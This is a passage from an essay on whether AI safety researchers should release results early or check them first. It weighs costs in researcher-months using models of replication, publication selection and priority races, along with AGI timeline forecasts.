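A general warning such as "these results are preliminary" halves both the gain and the loss, so it never changes which option is better. A specific warning might be, "We haven't compared this with a linear probe, so please don't rely on it to detect harmful requests yet." Someone who wants to use the method to suggest hypotheses can still start immediately. The last row may be too optimistic, since some readers will ignore the warning and some of the safer projects may be less valuable.

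Readers can remember a number and forget the warning attached to it, as happened with Sharkey's feature count. When a doubtful claim is easy to separate from the rest, a team can hold it back and release everything else. Sharkey's team could have published the method in 2022 without the count, and others would still have had the early start.

Early release with a later check works only if someone does the check. Authors may lose interest once a result is out, and outside funding can arrive too late. According to IFP, a traditional grant review can take 8 to 20 months from application to award, while the whole exposure window in the example is 12 months. The team should therefore decide who will do the check and find the money for it before the release.

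### How likely a new result is to hold

The value of p depends partly on how good a field is at choosing ideas to test. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) model a community of researchers who test hypotheses that are either true or false. At each step, a researcher tests a new hypothesis or retests a published one. True hypotheses produce positive results more often than false ones do. Other researchers judge a hypothesis only by its tally, which is the number of published positive results minus published negative ones.

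The chance that a hypothesis is true after one positive result is

b × power ÷ [b × power + (1 − b) × false-positive rate]

where b is the share of new hypotheses that are true and power is the chance that a test detects a true one. In the optimistic scenario, b is 10%, power is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%. The formula then gives 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A second positive result raises this to 97%.

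In the pessimistic scenario, b is 0.1%, power is 60% and the false-positive rate is 10%, so a first positive result is true only 0.6% of the time. McElreath and Smaldino find that when b is this low, a hypothesis needs a tally of five or more before it is probably true, because the weaknesses that make original studies unreliable also affect replications.

If the release example uses 64% instead of 70%, the advantage of checking first rises from 2.7 to 8.6 researcher-months. Authors should therefore consider how often similar ideas have worked before, as well as how convincing their experiment looks. A team that tried 50 methods and kept the best has a lower b, or a higher false-positive rate, than a team with one well-motivated idea.

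The model also helps researchers decide which negative results to publish quickly. Failed replications are usually more informative than successful ones, even when the replications have less power than the original studies. When replication and true hypotheses are both rare, withholding failed replications makes positive tallies more trustworthy only if the false-positive rate is above 50%. This supports the DeepMind team's decision to release its negative SAE results as informal notes instead of waiting for a paper.

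Negative first tests of new hypotheses are less valuable in the model because most new hypotheses are false, and publishing every initial failure leads replicators to spend time on ideas that have already failed once. But McElreath and Smaldino suspect their model exaggerates this effect, because it leaves out the effort people waste when they unknowingly repeat each other's failures. That waste is one of the main losses in an exposure estimate, so the model is a poor reason for a fellow not to write up a failed project.

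The model measures how reliable the published record becomes, but it doesn't estimate the value of the time spent. It also leaves out bias and disagreements about what the evidence means. The paper warns that one failed replication is often compatible with a true hypothesis, so people who keep working on a result after a single critique are not necessarily unreasonable.

Rewarding fast publication may lower p over time. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. In their model, laboratories that publish more are more likely to have their methods copied. Nobody cheats, but methods still get worse and false findings become more common. Replication slows the decline without stopping it. The release example leaves out this long-term effect because it considers only one result.

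### Which findings deserve attention

Putting a result online costs almost nothing, but it draws attention away from other results. Frankel and Kasy (2022) examine this trade-off in *Which Findings Should Be Published?* In their model, a journal sees a study and decides whether to publish it, and the public then chooses a policy. Publishing has a cost, which they suggest could represent the public's limited attention. A study is worth publishing only if it would change the policy enough to justify that cost.

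In one version of the model, the public chooses a quantity, such as a tax rate, and loses more the further the choice is from the ideal. The journal should then publish if

|X − μ| ≥ (1 + S²/σ²) × √C

where X is the study's estimate, S is its standard error (a measure of how noisy it is), μ is what people expected, σ is how uncertain they were, and C is the cost of publication.

Surprising results deserve attention sooner, but a rushed study's result has to be much more surprising than a careful one's. Suppose people expected a result of zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and C is 0.25. A careful study with a standard error of 0.5 deserves publication if its estimate is at least 0.625 from zero. A rushed study with a standard error of 2 needs an estimate at least 2.5 from zero.

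This rule can mislead readers. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are biased whenever publication depends on what a study found. If people hear mainly about surprising results, those results will tend to be exaggerated, so readers of an early AI safety result should allow for the unsurprising results that nobody posted.

Frankel and Kasy also consider the case where more evidence arrives later. A precise result that changes nothing today can then be worth publishing, because it stops people from overreacting to noisy evidence. For example, a careful finding that a new method performs as well as a linear probe might change nobody's plans this month, but it could stop ten people from switching after a lucky result next month.

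The model leaves out researchers' incentives. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) adds them and finds that the best rule also depends on what the research costs its authors and how easily they can manipulate the findings. Neither result can simply replace the release model, because neither estimates how many months other researchers spend on follow-up work.

### Races for credit

Authors may release a result early even when checking it first would be better for the field, because they get the credit for being first while other people bear most of the loss. In the release example, the authors bear none of the 21.6 researcher-months lost unless they also follow up the result.

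Several economic models study this incentive as a race. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model researchers who each have a breakthrough in private and must decide how long to develop it before revealing it. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) extend this approach by letting researchers decide how hard to try to enter a race. Two scientists work on the same problem without seeing each other's progress. More time gives better work but increases the risk of finishing second. Ignoring the cost of waiting for a reward, each scientist chooses a working time m to maximise

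P × Q(m) × [π × A + (1 − π) × B]

where P is the project's potential, Q(m) is the quality reached after m months, π is the chance of finishing first, and A and B are the shares of credit for first and second place. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

The model predicts that scientists will rush more when a competitor is more likely or when second place gets much less credit. Important projects attract more competitors, so the most important work should also be the most rushed.

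Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures. They measured quality using the database's scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, and predicted each project's potential from what was known before it began. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were completed more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

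High-potential proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to add a wide variety of structures to the collection, and who cared less about being first. The link between potential and low quality was weaker for these groups, which suggests that competition causes at least part of the link. In a survey experiment with 8,237 researchers in ten fields, which did not include computer science, people also expected to finish a project sooner when they thought it was more competitive.

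Whether rushing wastes effort depends on whether the next researcher has to repeat work. Hill and Stein imagine a biologist who publishes a survey of egg proteins from 350 bird species instead of waiting a year to cover 700. Someone else can add the missing species without redoing the first 350. But suppose a scientist spends six months on a rough protein structure that would have been good after a year. Anyone who wants the better version has to grow new crystals and spend the full year, so the two projects take 18 months instead of 12.

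A missing baseline in an AI safety paper is easier to fix than a flaw in the training data, provided its authors share their code and data. For example, another team can add a linear probe without retraining the sparse autoencoders. If the training data is flawed, researchers may have to redo every later experiment.

Hill and Stein estimate that later versions eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to rushing. They count between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on the definition. At $120,000 each, these cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The high figure probably far overstates repair costs, since it includes more than 30,000 repeats that did not improve on the original. But the calculation covers only the cost of redoing the rushed work. Hill and Stein don't count the projects that relied on that work, and in AI safety such projects account for most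 of the cost of a weakened result.

Giving more credit for publishing second would reduce the pressure to rush. In structural biology, papers that come second receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped*. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulate a scientific community where rewarding whoever publishes first leads to studies with smaller samples. Rewarding second results better weakens this effect, as does making studies harder to start. An AI safety fellowship could promise fellows full credit for a careful result even if another team publishes first.

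Pressure to publish early also has benefits. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes how publishing one stage of a larger problem lets competitors begin the next stage immediately. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) finds that when many people work on a project, sharing partial progress is critical to moving as fast as possible, and that well-designed rewards for each part can make sharing worthwhile for everyone. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) adds that other researchers may run tests the original team would never have tried. Logan Smith's discovery of the mistake in Sharkey's report is a small example.

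These arguments apply best when each stage is either solved or unsolved and others can easily tell which. A mathematical proof usually meets this condition. A claim that a tool will be useful for safety does not, so people can spend months on the next stage before they learn that the previous one was never solved.

### When timelines are short

Some researchers expect very capable AI systems soon and argue that safety results should be released as fast as possible. Forecasts of when such systems will arrive vary widely. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Experts in a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition of general AI.

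Shorter timelines make each month of research more valuable because fewer remain. As of October 2026, a three-month delay would use up 14% of the time until August 2028, 4% until October 2032, and 1% until 2050. A 12-month exposure window would use up 55%, 17% and 4%. If every month becomes twice as valuable, the gain and the loss in the release example both double, the gain from 18.9 to 37.8 and the loss from 21.6 to 43.2, so checking first is still slightly better.

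A deadline changes the comparison only if it falls within the exposure window. Suppose research that arrives more than eight months from now will be too late to matter. If the check would have caught the fault, people who start now waste eight months instead of 12, and the expected loss falls from 21.6 to 14.4 researcher-months. If the check would have missed it, people who start now waste eight months before the deadline, three more than those who wait for the check. This adds 5.4 researcher-months, for a total of 19.8.

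That is still more than the gain of 18.9. With these inputs, releasing now is better only if the deadline is less than seven and a half months away. All the forecast dates above are much later, but a team may face an earlier deadline of its own, such as a company's decision about which monitoring method to use.

Short timelines can also change the inputs. A new line of research that needs five years to produce results has little advantage over other work if only two years remain. Software and skills left over from failed projects also have less time to be useful, but so do those the alternatives would have produced, so the net-loss share could rise or fall.

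A team in a hurry can often shorten the check by splitting it among several people. If three people can do in one month what one person would do in three, the check still takes 3 researcher-months of work, but the loss from the delay falls from 18.9 to 6.3 researcher-months. Checking first is then better by 12.3 researcher-months, after subtracting the work of the check. Some checks are harder to divide, but tests on separate datasets or against separate baselines can usually run at the same time.
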